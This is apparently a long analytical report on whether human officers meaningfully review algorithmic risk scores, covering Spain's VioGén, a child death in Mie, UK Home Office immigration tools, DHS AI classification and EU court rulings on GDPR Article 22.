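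Even in this case, nobody knows what the judge would have decided without the rating. The lack of a criminal record might have been enough to lead to the same decision, and the file on a single death offers no comparison group, unlike the simulated flight tasks.

### What 98 homicides can show

The Times reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the VioGén ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Fifty-five of the women (56%) had a rating of negligible or low risk.

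The 56% figure is not the tool's error rate, because the 98 cases include only women who died. An error rate would also have to count the much larger number of women with low ratings who came to no further harm. Of the 92,000 active cases in 2024, 83% had one of the lower ratings. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of homicide, we would expect about 83% of the homicide victims to have had a lower rating too.

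The table gives a rough estimate of the difference. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the women reported as victims since 2007 have died this way after an assessment, or about 30 in 100,000. The table splits those 30 deaths using the Times' 56% and the 100,000 women using the 83%.

| Rating | Women | Killed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 17 | about 1 in 4,900 |
| Medium or higher | 17,000 | 13 | about 1 in 1,300 |

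On these figures, women with higher ratings were almost four times as likely to die, so the ratings did help predict danger. The figures come from different years, and the 98 women may not be typical of all 247 whom VioGén had rated before their deaths. The true difference in danger could also be larger, because the police gave more protection to the women with higher ratings.

Yet most of the deaths are in the first row, among the women with the least protection. The police could try to prevent these deaths by treating low ratings as medium, but they would have to protect 83,000 more women to reach the 17 who were killed. An officer may rightly suspect that some women rated low will be killed, but that gives him almost no help in deciding which ratings to raise.

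The ministry objects to the Times' count because some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. The objection is fair, but the ministry declined to disclose the ratings of all 247 women, which would have allowed a better count. Another 743 women killed since 2007 had no rating because nobody had reported their cases to the police.

New violence short of murder is common enough to be a better test. According to the ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low one reported further harm. These aren't error rates either, since a low rating is an estimate of probability and may correspond to roughly a one-in-seven chance of further harm. But they show that a low rating should give little reassurance. Judging the formula would also require the rates for medium, high and extreme cases, and even those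 would be hard to interpret, because if a patrol outside a woman's home keeps her attacker away, her high rating will look like a false alarm.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The same 2024 investigation reports, citing unnamed officials, that Spanish police accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time. The figure comes without a period, a number of cases or a breakdown by risk level. It is therefore best read as an official estimate from before the 2025 redesign, and it does not show how often police accept low ratings in particular.

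People often treat the figure as proof that officers defer to the software. Suppose police receive 1,000 ratings, of which 100 are wrong, and override 50. The acceptance rate is 95%, but the results depend on which 50 they choose (assuming that overriding a wrong rating always puts it right):

| How officers choose the 50 overrides | Wrong ratings corrected | Right ratings spoiled | Wrong ratings at the end |
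|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ratings | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Half wrong, half right | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| At random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The acceptance rate is the same in all three rows, but the overrides are useful only if more than 25 of them are corrective. Officers halved the number of errors in the first row, and in the last they would have done better to accept every rating.

If 10% of the ratings are wrong and officers override 5%, they can catch at most half of the errors. If only 2% are wrong, a 5% override rate is too high, because at least 30 of the 50 overrides in every 1,000 ratings must change a correct rating. An acceptance rate is hard to judge without an error rate, and nobody has a good error rate for VioGén. Some of the wrong ratings in Spain will also be too high, and officers can't lower those.

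The figure also does not show what officers would have thought on their own. They have interviewed the woman and chosen every answer before the rating appears, so they may agree with it because it is based on their own view of the case. An experienced officer can probably guess the level before pressing the button. An officer who thinks a case is serious may already have answered "yes" where the answer was uncertain, in which case the rating comes out high and the officer has no reason to override it.

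This also makes it harder to doubt a low rating than it was in Allegheny, where screeners could see records that the faulty software had missed. A Spanish officer who forgot to ask about a threat has no second screen showing it. Luz, a woman from southern Spain, told the Times that she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, partly because she knew some of them, and so repeatedly got low ratings. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme. The earlier officers may have had no evidence against the low ratings, in which case accepting them would not count as automation bias.

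The ministry could learn more at little cost by having officers record their own estimate before the rating appears, and by having a second team reinterview a random sample of women whose low ratings officers had accepted. The reassessment form already comes close to the first measure, because officers record on it how great the woman thinks her risk is and whether they agree with her. An officer who thinks she is right to be afraid but leaves the rating at low has at least recorded the disagreement.

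### The case for VioGén and its revisions

The ministry's main argument is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of gender-violence cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, says Spain would have more homicides without it. Antonio Pueyo of the University of Barcelona, who also worked on it, argues that it helps young, inexperienced officers recognise dangers they might otherwise miss.

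Pueyo's argument is plausible. Before VioGén, a woman's protection depended more on which officer was on duty, and with a list of 35 questions, every officer at least has to ask about threats and weapons. The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence, because the average case may be less severe if more women now report violence earlier, and the police measures may have helped whether or not the ratings were accurate. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, says its effectiveness remains unclear. The government had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. In its own manual, the ministry describes the H-scale's validation results as satisfactory but recommends caution because homicide is hard to estimate.

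The ministry has since redesigned the system. The new platform, VioGén-2, went into use in October 2024 and the new protocol on 1 July 2025, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). In 2024, officials talked about adding AI that could learn on its own, but the protocol states that the system uses no machine learning and that its cut-off points don't change as it runs.

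For officers, the most important change is probably that the system no longer has a negligible level. The ministry says the name was inaccurate because some women rated at that level later suffered serious attacks. An officer may be slower to close the file on a woman at "low" risk than on one whose risk the system did "not appreciate". But "low" now presumably covers women from two groups whose rates of further harm used to be 8% and 14%, so the rating is less informative than before. The protocol splits the low level in two based on whether a court has ordered protective measures, not on the woman's answers.

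Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry is preparing another revision of the assessment protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to introduce it. On 1 December, the acting interior minister announced indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). New questions would help in cases like Luz's only if women feel able to answer them.

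A better form also won't give staff more time to assess cases. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports that VioGén had about 111,000 active and supervised cases in September 2026. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) cites a specialist prosecutor who considers VioGén-2 a "good" tool. But the units that assess victims are overloaded or don't yet exist in some places. When VioGén marks a case as potentially lethal, it recommends a further assessment through the courts, but that recommendation has little effect if nobody is free to carry it out.

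### A death in Mie

The Japan Times (2023) reported in July that a four-year-old girl had died in the city of Tsu after Mie Prefecture decided, based on an AI assessment, not to take her into temporary custody. The prefecture had introduced the software in 2020. It used about 13,000 past cases to show how often staff had taken similar children into custody. The story seemed to be a clear example of an omission error, and it spread abroad. Fox News attributed the decision to the Japanese police, although it was made by a child guidance centre, the public office that handles abuse reports. The prefecture's governor said that the AI figures were "only for reference".

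*三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (March 2024), the report of Mie Prefecture's child-death review committee, concludes instead that the AI result played almost no part in the decision. Staff normally couldn't see a result until the next day. They used their tablets mainly to share photographs and notes, and the login records showed no sign that the caseworker or a supervisor had looked at the result the same day.

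The committee, whose members included a law professor, a lawyer and a child psychiatrist, criticised the centre severely on almost every other point, which makes it less likely that it found the software harmless to protect the prefecture that appointed it. Login records are also better evidence than a governor's statement. They don't rule out that someone looked at the rating later and felt reassured about a decision already taken.

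The committee found other reasons for the decision. In February 2022, the girl's nursery reported bruises on both her cheeks and ears. The centre's staff spoke to her mother first, and only at the front door, so they never saw the bed or the toy box said to have caused the injuries. The mother made a better impression than they had expected from her history, and they trusted her. On the risk-assessment sheet, they ticked "no" for items they hadn't checked.

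The software compared cases by the items on this sheet, so its results would have treated unchecked dangers as absent. A caseworker who consulted it for a second opinion would have received a percentage based partly on the staff's own assumptions. The percentage also described what staff had done with similar children, not what had happened to those children. If staff had often been too reluctant to step in, their reluctance would have lowered the percentage.

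The girl stopped attending nursery altogether in July 2022. By December the centre knew this, and that she had missed a health check and the nursery wanted someone to visit. It checked that her older sister was going to school and took this as a sign that the risk was not high. Nobody from the centre went to see the girl. On 17 May 2023, staff noticed from a contractor's report that about ten months had passed, and on 26 May she died. The police later arrested her mother.

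These are the mistakes one would expect from officers whose software had rated a case low-risk, but software played almost no part in Mie. A transfer of caseworkers, a polite mother and a sister at school were enough to cause them. So when an agency that does use a tool overlooks an unflagged case, the tool isn't necessarily the cause. To test whether it is, researchers would have to compare similar cases with and without a low-risk score, and the fault in Allegheny is the closest thing to such a comparison in public services.

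The committee thought the AI could become useful with more data, a better system and trained staff, and it didn't recommend giving up the software. It also wanted staff to reassess the risk whenever a child's situation changes, for instance when she stops coming to nursery.

### The tool that Japan postponed

Japan's national child-welfare authority was meanwhile developing its own AI tool to help local centres decide whether to remove a child from an abusive home. In March 2025, *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported that the tool was wrong in about 60% of test cases and that the authority had postponed its introduction. The authority still intended to use AI to reduce the centres' administrative work.

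The 60% error rate doesn't show whether the tool tended to miss danger or exaggerate it. On a yes-or-no question, that rate would be worse than a coin toss, so the testers may have used unusually difficult cases or graded the answers on a finer scale. The authority found the problem before any officer had to. If the tool were wrong in 600 of 1,000 cases and staff overrode 50 of its answers, 550 errors would remain even if every override corrected an error.

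## Internal documents on recommendations to immigration officers

Manuals and forms can show how much trouble it takes to reject a tool's output, unlike acceptance rates such as the roughly 95% reported for Spanish police using VioGén. The UK Home Office, which oversees immigration, has released manuals for two of its tools after freedom-of-information requests, with many passages blacked out. One tool recommends people for enforcement action, such as detention or removal from the country. The other recommended whether people facing deportation should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag.

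The fullest account of both tools is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint that the London campaign group sent to Britain's data-protection regulator (the ICO) in August 2025. Privacy International wants the regulator to stop the Home Office using the tools, so it has reason to describe them unfavourably. But it has published the manuals on a page called *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, so others can check its account.

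### What IPIC recommends

The Home Office began piloting Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in 2016 and has extended it to more kinds of work since 2019. The software searches immigration records for people who meet a fixed set of conditions, which staff call a "business rule", and recommends a next step for each person. IPIC uses no machine learning. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists it among the tools that the Home Office is trying out or using.

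Privacy International identified six groups of rules. The Home Office blacked out many of the exact actions, so Privacy International inferred some of them from inspection reports and policy documents.

| Group of rules | What an accepted recommendation can lead to |
|---|---|
| Returns preparation | Steps towards removing the person from the UK |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme cases | Probably detention or removal of Europeans whom the Home Office refused status after Brexit |
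| Digital reporting | Setting up a person on immigration bail to report digitally |
| Reporting and offender management | Voluntary return, an emergency travel document, or detention when the person comes to report |
| Tracing | Action against people who have lost contact with the Home Office |
| Interventions and sanctions | Sharing the person's details with other public bodies, which may charge for health care or stop benefits |

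A manager sets up a work group for one kind of action and assigns caseworkers to it. Under some rules, the manager can also filter the list by age or nationality, and the Home Office's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for a charter flight. By the time a caseworker opens a case, the rule and the manager's choices have already determined that this person should be considered for this action.

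The caseworker reviews only people whom IPIC has recommended. In most enforcement work, people left out are unlikely to object, but the tracing team's priorities include missing children and vulnerable adults as well as people the Home Office wants to remove. If the rules passed over a missing child, the review process that Privacy International describes would not bring the child's file to a caseworker's attention.

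### What the caseworker sees

The screen for returns preparation has tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal (such as an undecided asylum claim), harm, family status and vulnerability. Caseworkers should also look at the Home Office's main casework databases before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate.

A caseworker who does this has more to go on than a Spanish police officer looking at a VioGén rating, since the databases may contain something IPIC has missed, but less than a call screener in Allegheny County, who had also spoken to the person reporting the family. IPIC draws on the Home Office's own records, so a mistake in those records could produce a wrong recommendation and then appear to confirm it. The person concerned might spot the mistake at once, but the Home Office doesn't tell people that IPIC has recommended them, and they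 have no way to comment on it.

The instructions for checking recommendations vary. For failed EU Settlement Scheme cases, the manual instructs caseworkers to consult the databases before changing a decision, but does not instruct them to do so before making the first one. For digital reporting, caseworkers should confirm the personal details and accept only appropriate recommendations. Privacy International objects that none of the manuals explains how to weigh the facts. A lawful decision to detain someone, for example, depends on how soon removal is likely, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities.

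This criticism is weaker than it may seem, because the Home Office has separate guidance on detention and a software manual is an odd place to repeat it. The omission would matter if caseworkers treated accepting the recommendation as the whole decision, but we can't learn from a manual whether they do.

### What accepting and rejecting require

A caseworker can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but to reject one she has to choose a reason from a list. She also has to update other Home Office systems, or IPIC may recommend the same person again. Most of the rules also let her put a recommendation on hold, for instance to ask a manager, but that requires a reason too.

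| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Required, from a list |
| Work in other systems | Staff must enter the action for it to happen | Staff must update the record to prevent a repeat |
| Time to change the decision under most rules | 5 days | 20 days |

If choosing a reason and updating the record took three minutes, a caseworker would spend an hour rejecting 20 recommendations. Under pressure from a backlog, that might lead her to accept some doubtful recommendations. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the unequal requirements as "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny.

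But accepting also creates work. The Home Office points out that nothing happens to the person until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system. Under the digital-reporting rules, the user who accepts a recommendation must then set the person up for digital reporting, which may well take longer than rejecting it. Which choice is easier for the caseworker therefore depends on who does the follow-up. Accepting is easy for a caseworker who only reviews names if a colleague at a reporting centre carries out the detention. The published parts of the manuals specify who does the follow-up for digital reporting but not for detention.

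The difference in time limits is also hard to interpret. For returns preparation, digital reporting, reporting and offender management, and tracing, the Home Office has 5 days to reverse an acceptance in IPIC and 20 days to reverse a rejection. Privacy International treats this as another push towards accepting, but an unsure caseworker might prefer to reject, knowing that she has longer to change her mind. The disadvantage for the person concerned is clearer, because there is less time to reverse a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection, although someone may still notice the mistake later.

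The manuals give a sensible reason for recording why caseworkers reject recommendations, which is to find faults in the rules or the data. With a list of screeners' reasons for overriding scores, Allegheny County might have found its software fault sooner. Under the interventions and sanctions rules, IPIC managers should also tell the team responsible for the software if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International found no definition of "too many". The notice could help expose a bad rule, or it could make a manager uneasy about a caseworker who rejects many recommendations. The complaint mentions no similar notice about too many acceptances, although these might mean that caseworkers had stopped checking.

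Asking only for reasons to reject helps the Home Office find recommendations that were wrong and that somebody noticed. It does nothing to reveal those that were wrong and that everybody accepted. (Requiring reasons for acceptance as well is one possible remedy.)

### Correcting the record behind a flag

Updating the record matters because an officer who dismisses a flag without correcting the data behind it may only postpone the problem. The Home Office had this problem with another system, Helios, which replaced its border watch-list platform on 2 October 2024. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), inaccurate records led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks.

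Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios users couldn't amend records and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office hadn't set up a proper way to do this. It had also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify which record needed correcting. Between 2 and 11 October, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer fix the records.

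The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. So border officers can notice that a record is wrong, and many will report it once they have a way to. The figures don't show how many wrong records officers missed, or whether officers who doubted a record let travellers through or detained them anyway because they couldn't correct it.

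With both Helios and IPIC, an officer may be free to ignore a flag and still be unable to stop it from reappearing later. The reprimand concerns Helios, though, and is not evidence of how caseworkers handle IPIC's recommendations.

### The pilot's higher acceptance rate

The Home Office evaluated the IPIC pilot and released a partly redacted summary. Privacy International quotes the summary as reporting an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems, and takes this as a sign that IPIC's design encourages rubber-stamping.

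The rate could equally have risen because IPIC made better recommendations. Suppose staff used to receive lists of 100 people, of whom 50 were suitable for the action, and accepted those 50 along with 10 of the others, an acceptance rate of 60%. If 80 of the 100 people on IPIC's list are suitable and staff check as carefully as before, they will accept those 80 and 4 of the other 20. The acceptance rate will rise to 84%, while the number of people wrongly put forward will fall from 10 to 4. The rate would also be 84% if IPIC's list were no better than the old one but careless staff accepted the 50 suitable people and wrongly put forward 34 of the others.

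To tell these apart, the Home Office could mix a sample of accepted cases with similar cases IPIC didn't recommend, and give them to experienced staff without saying which ones IPIC recommended. The Home Office already tests a random sample of data from its rules every year, and managers in the sanctions team told inspectors that staff sampled 100 cases a month. The complaint gives no results from either check. Some of the other checks described in the manuals are limited. For digital reporting, the "assurance" function produces reports on how many people staff have moved to digital reporting.

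The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, and it recommended changing the list. Hurried staff may have clicked "not listed" without thinking because it was the quickest option, or caseworkers may have had good reasons that the list's designers hadn't foreseen, as when a screener in Allegheny knew that a child's father was in jail. Either way, the recorded reasons were less useful for finding faults than the Home Office had intended. The option still appears in the 2023 returns-preparation manual, and the box for explaining it is optional.

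Lawyers at Duncan Lewis, a firm that represents migrants, searched their clients' files for references to IPIC. They found at least one rejected recommendation, though most of what they found is blacked out in the public version of the complaint. Privacy International says the cases were clear-cut, such as a person who lacked a travel document or had an obvious barrier to removal, and infers that caseworkers review cases superficially. That is possible, but a reason chosen from a list will usually look simple, however long the caseworker thought about it. The files show that caseworkers sometimes reject recommendations, but they don't show how often, because they cover only one firm's clients.

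The Home Office could find out much more from its own data. Managers can produce reports on all activity in IPIC over periods of up to six months, and the system keeps each recommendation for at least five years. That should be enough to calculate acceptance rates for each rule. If the system also logs when caseworkers open and close a case, the Home Office could see whether they typically accept recommendations within seconds, though a quick acceptance might mean only that the case was easy.

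### The Home Office's position and the complaint

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office's response when Privacy International challenged its refusal to release more information. The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, isn't a trained model or an automated decision-making tool, and does no profiling. It said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It also said that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages them to reject any action they consider inappropriate.

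The ICO accepted all this in November 2024, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could lawfully withhold information that might help people evade immigration controls. It did not investigate how caseworkers review recommendations. The claim about profiling also conflicts with the Home Office's own data-protection assessment. According to Privacy International, the Home Office accepts in that assessment that IPIC involves profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects.

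The absence of targets counts in the Home Office's favour, because a target for acceptances would be a direct reason to approve doubtful cases, but it doesn't remove the pressure of a backlog. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, its first account of the manuals, asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when that is so much less work than examining them. The answer can't be found in the manuals, because it depends on what supervisors expect and how many cases each caseworker has to clear in a day.

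Privacy International concedes that, strictly speaking, the Home Office doesn't use IPIC to grant or refuse permission to enter or stay, to order a removal, or to set bail conditions. A recommendation for digital reporting, for instance, concerns how a person will meet an existing reporting condition. But the group argues that the recommendations are part of the process that leads to such decisions. If IPIC recommends someone for detention at their next visit to a reporting centre, a caseworker still has to agree, but without the recommendation perhaps nobody would have considered detaining that person on that day.

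The complaint argues that this kind of review is not meaningful and that the Home Office may be breaking the rules on solely automated decisions. Whether those rules apply depends on what the reviewer can really do. The complaint asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools or make them lawful. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported soon afterwards that the regulator was looking into the claims. In early 2026, Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* said the group was still waiting for a decision. The Helios reprimand of November 2026 doesn't decide the complaint.

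### A review tool that couldn't recommend removing the tag

The complaint's second subject is the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office began using in November 2022. British law requires the Home Office to monitor people electronically if they are on immigration bail and liable to deportation, unless this would be impractical or breach their human rights. Many of them have served prison sentences. Staff review each person's monitoring every three months, and the tool produced a recommendation for each review.

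The caseworker first gathered information on the person's health, offences, barriers to removal and compliance with bail conditions. When she entered an identity number, the form automatically filled in some details, including the person's sentence and a "harm score". She then answered questions about whether the person had a documented vulnerability, had let the tag's battery run down, had tampered with the strap or had missed appointments. If a tag had been out of contact for more than seven days without an accepted explanation, the tool treated the person as non-compliant.

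At the end, the tool displayed either red, which meant keeping the ankle tag, or green, which meant moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. The handheld tracker also records location around the clock and requires several scans a day. According to Privacy International, the tool had no result for ending the monitoring.

The harm score, which depended on the offence, set the minimum time on each device. It had five tiers, running from below 150 to 600. Illegal entry counted as low harm, theft as medium and false imprisonment as very high. A person in the second-highest tier, which typically corresponded to a six-year sentence, would spend at least 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on the handheld device. Reviews took place every three months, so those at months three, six and nine would come before the 12-month minimum had passed. However carefully the caseworker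 read the file at those reviews, she could not change the device unless there was something like a documented vulnerability.

The Home Office's bail policy describes these periods as indicative. In the training materials, however, caseworkers had to confirm that the minimum had passed before approving a move. Privacy International found no step at which they could decide that the score overstated the danger. It also found no explanation of how the tool calculated the score, so even a sceptical caseworker would have struggled to show that it was wrong.

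Other steps made it harder to move someone to a handheld device than to leave the ankle tag on. If the caseworker judged that a vulnerability justified the handheld device, the form called for confirmation that a sufficiently senior official had authorised the request. Every move to a handheld device also needed approval from an authorising officer, who could send the case back. When the caseworker kept someone on an ankle tag, she received feedback from a quality check, but it is unclear from the materials whether the checker could reverse her decision.

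An agency might reasonably want a second opinion before relaxing the monitoring of someone with a serious conviction. This affects the caseworker much as the weekly list did in the invented child-protection office, because her decision gets more scrutiny if she chooses the milder option. Here the extra scrutiny applied even when the tool had recommended that option, so the design encouraged caseworkers to continue tagging more than it encouraged them to follow the tool's recommendation.

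The tool also produced wording for the decision. One standard text refers to the person's offending history and continues, "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned". A court or lawyer might later read this as evidence that the caseworker had weighed the case, but the wording would be the same if the caseworker had only clicked through the form. Privacy International lists three disclosed review forms, which cover staying on an ankle tag, staying on a handheld device, and moving from one to the other. None covers ending monitoring, even though the training materials told caseworkers to consider whether the person still needed it.

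### What the 0.9% figure shows

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, staff carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews. They ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International cites this as evidence that human oversight was defective.

The figure does show that ending monitoring was possible. The tool could not have recommended it in any of the 16 cases, so somebody must have gone beyond its two options. This counts against the claim that caseworkers had no way to do so, although the steps may have been slow or obscure. The Home Office blacked out the screenshot showing what happened after a caseworker rejected a recommendation.

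Sixteen is not necessarily too few, because the law makes monitoring the default for this group and a careful reviewer with no software might also end it rarely. The figure also leaves out reviews requested by the person or a lawyer, which a separate team handled without the tool. People without a lawyer would have depended more on the quarterly reviews. Privacy International cites an estimate that 57% of asylum claimants, a group that overlaps with tag wearers, had no legal-aid representative in late 2024.

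The 0.9% figure excludes overrides that didn't end the monitoring, so it isn't an override rate either. For example, it doesn't count a caseworker who overrode a red result by moving someone to a handheld device. Caseworkers may have done this often or never.

A better test would compare these reviews with later ones done without the tool. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool saved effort. If staff still ended monitoring in about 1% of quarterly reviews after that, the missing option probably made little difference. If the share rose to 5% for similar people, the tool had probably kept it low.

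Privacy International doubts that the Home Office stopped using the tool. It cites a May 2024 letter to a tag wearer's lawyers, which said that staff had entered the client's details into a support tool at a scheduled review. But the date of that review is blacked out, so it could have taken place before August 2023. The January 2025 bail policy still says that decision-makers "may have access to" such a tool, though that doesn't prove they do. Anyone comparing the two periods would first need to establish when the tool was in use.

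Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports people, reportedly removed the option to recommend release from its detention risk tool. Researchers can estimate how much a tool's recommendations influence officers by comparing override rates before and after such a change. If officers kept releasing the same kinds of people, they would override the tool more often, because it would now recommend detaining people it used to recommend releasing. If the override rate barely changed and releases fell, the old recommendations had probably been influencing officers. Researchers would still have to account for any new orders to detain more people, since the government may have issued them when it changed the software.

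### Human review as a reason for fewer safeguards

American agencies also use human review to decide which safeguards a tool needs. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the border agency, classifies its AI tools. Under an April 2025 White House policy, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must then assess its effects, train its users and let people appeal, unless a senior official waives a requirement.

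The policy presumes that certain kinds of tools are high-impact. In its public inventory, DHS says several of its tools in these categories aren't high-impact, because staff don't rely fully on the output to make decisions. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that people can't review an output without being influenced by it. The system has already selected what to include and what to leave out, and an officer can't forget the output after reading it.

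Froude is right that a final human decision doesn't prove independence, but the argument goes too far if it implies that any influence makes an output a principal basis for the decision. The German radiologists saw all of their alerts and dismissed 73% of them. Tools differ in how much their outputs determine decisions, and an agency can measure this.

DHS's reasoning has a more basic weakness. A tool can be a principal basis for a decision even if officers don't rely on it fully, because the policy's wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. If an officer detained someone mainly because of a score and partly because of an interview, the score would be a principal basis for the detention even though she didn't rely on it fully.

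One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Human review can correct a false alarm after a wasted trip, for example when agents arrive and find a cow. But Froude notes that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. If the tower fails to detect an injured person in the desert, agents have no alert to review.

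## When the law treats a human decision as real

European data-protection law also gives agencies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A separate EU directive places similar restrictions on automated decisions in police work against crime.

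People subject to an automated decision have extra rights to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it, give their side, contest the result and have a person intervene. These extra rights don't apply if an officer made the decision. An agency that adds a reviewer who approves everything could therefore leave people with fewer rights than if it had let the software decide alone, unless regulators look at what the reviewer does.

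Green quotes guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU data-protection authorities, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should weigh all the relevant information. The Working Party and Britain's ICO have also warned that if reviewers agree with a tool too often, the decisions should count as solely automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test on its own, as is Wagner's demand for regular disagreement.

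The officer in the hypothetical child-protection office would probably meet the tests of authority and competence, because she could have closed the file and she knew why the flag was wrong. A regulator who asked only about those two things would not examine the form or the supervisor's weekly list.

### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about a loan. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms.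 It refused to reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU's judges rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. On the effects, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a bank "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the score itself is the decision, and it is unlawful unless an exception applies.

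The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Bank staff were presumably free to lend to someone with a low score, but this didn't help SCHUFA. On the court's reasoning, the automated decision came earlier, when the software produced the score. An agency whose officers may override a tool but almost never do can therefore still fall under Article 22.

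### When a public officer receives the score

The court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. Spanish police reportedly change few of VioGén's ratings, so the ratings look more like SCHUFA's score than the mandatory flags that staff in Allegheny County often overrode. But officers might have reached most of the same ratings without the tool. The court did not ask how many applicants the banks would have refused anyway. If agreement with the score is enough, Article 22 will apply even to conscientious officers who use an accurate tool. A test based on influence would require evidence of what officers would have done without the score, which few agencies collect.

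According to Verfassungsblog, the same score can count as a decision at a bank that treats it as the only criterion, but not at one that weighs it with other facts. This creates a practical difficulty because some duties to inform people apply before anyone processes their data, when the company that produces the score may not know how its clients will use it. A score from the same software could likewise count as a decision in one child-protection office but not in another.

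The worry about a gap in protection is also weaker when an agency runs its own tool, since it should be able to explain both the score and the decision. Austrian courts have still applied the SCHUFA test to such a tool, software that the national employment service (AMS) had for estimating job seekers' chances of finding work and sorting them into three groups. Those in the lowest group could still get most kinds of support but not expensive specialised training. In August 2020 the data-protection authority banned the system from January 2021. A federal court overturned the ban, but the supreme administrative court set that ruling aside two weeks after SCHUFA (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) discuss the supreme administrative court's ruling as one possible answer to the problems of automated decisions in public administration.

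The federal court had to reconsider the case, and on 1 September 2025 it ruled for the AMS a second time. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) attributes the ruling mainly to the fact that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the result. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the arrangements in more detail. Advisers always interviewed job seekers before assessing them. They were trained to consider things the software left out, such as motivation, debts and housing. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check a doubtful one, and the software couldn't overwrite their corrections. The AMS also monitored corrections so it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the score.

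The data-protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions and the controls. This reasoning relies heavily on the instructions. Polish advisers also had authority to change the category, but some managers discouraged them from using it. The interview and the monitoring are better reasons for the court's conclusion, because the interview gave advisers information of their own and the monitoring could have shown whether they used it.

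The AMS won its case too late to save the system. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had to delete all the data after the ban and that the project has ended permanently. But the test is still in use. In June 2026, in a case about a credit score, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated that profiling is itself an automated decision if its result largely guides what somebody else does.

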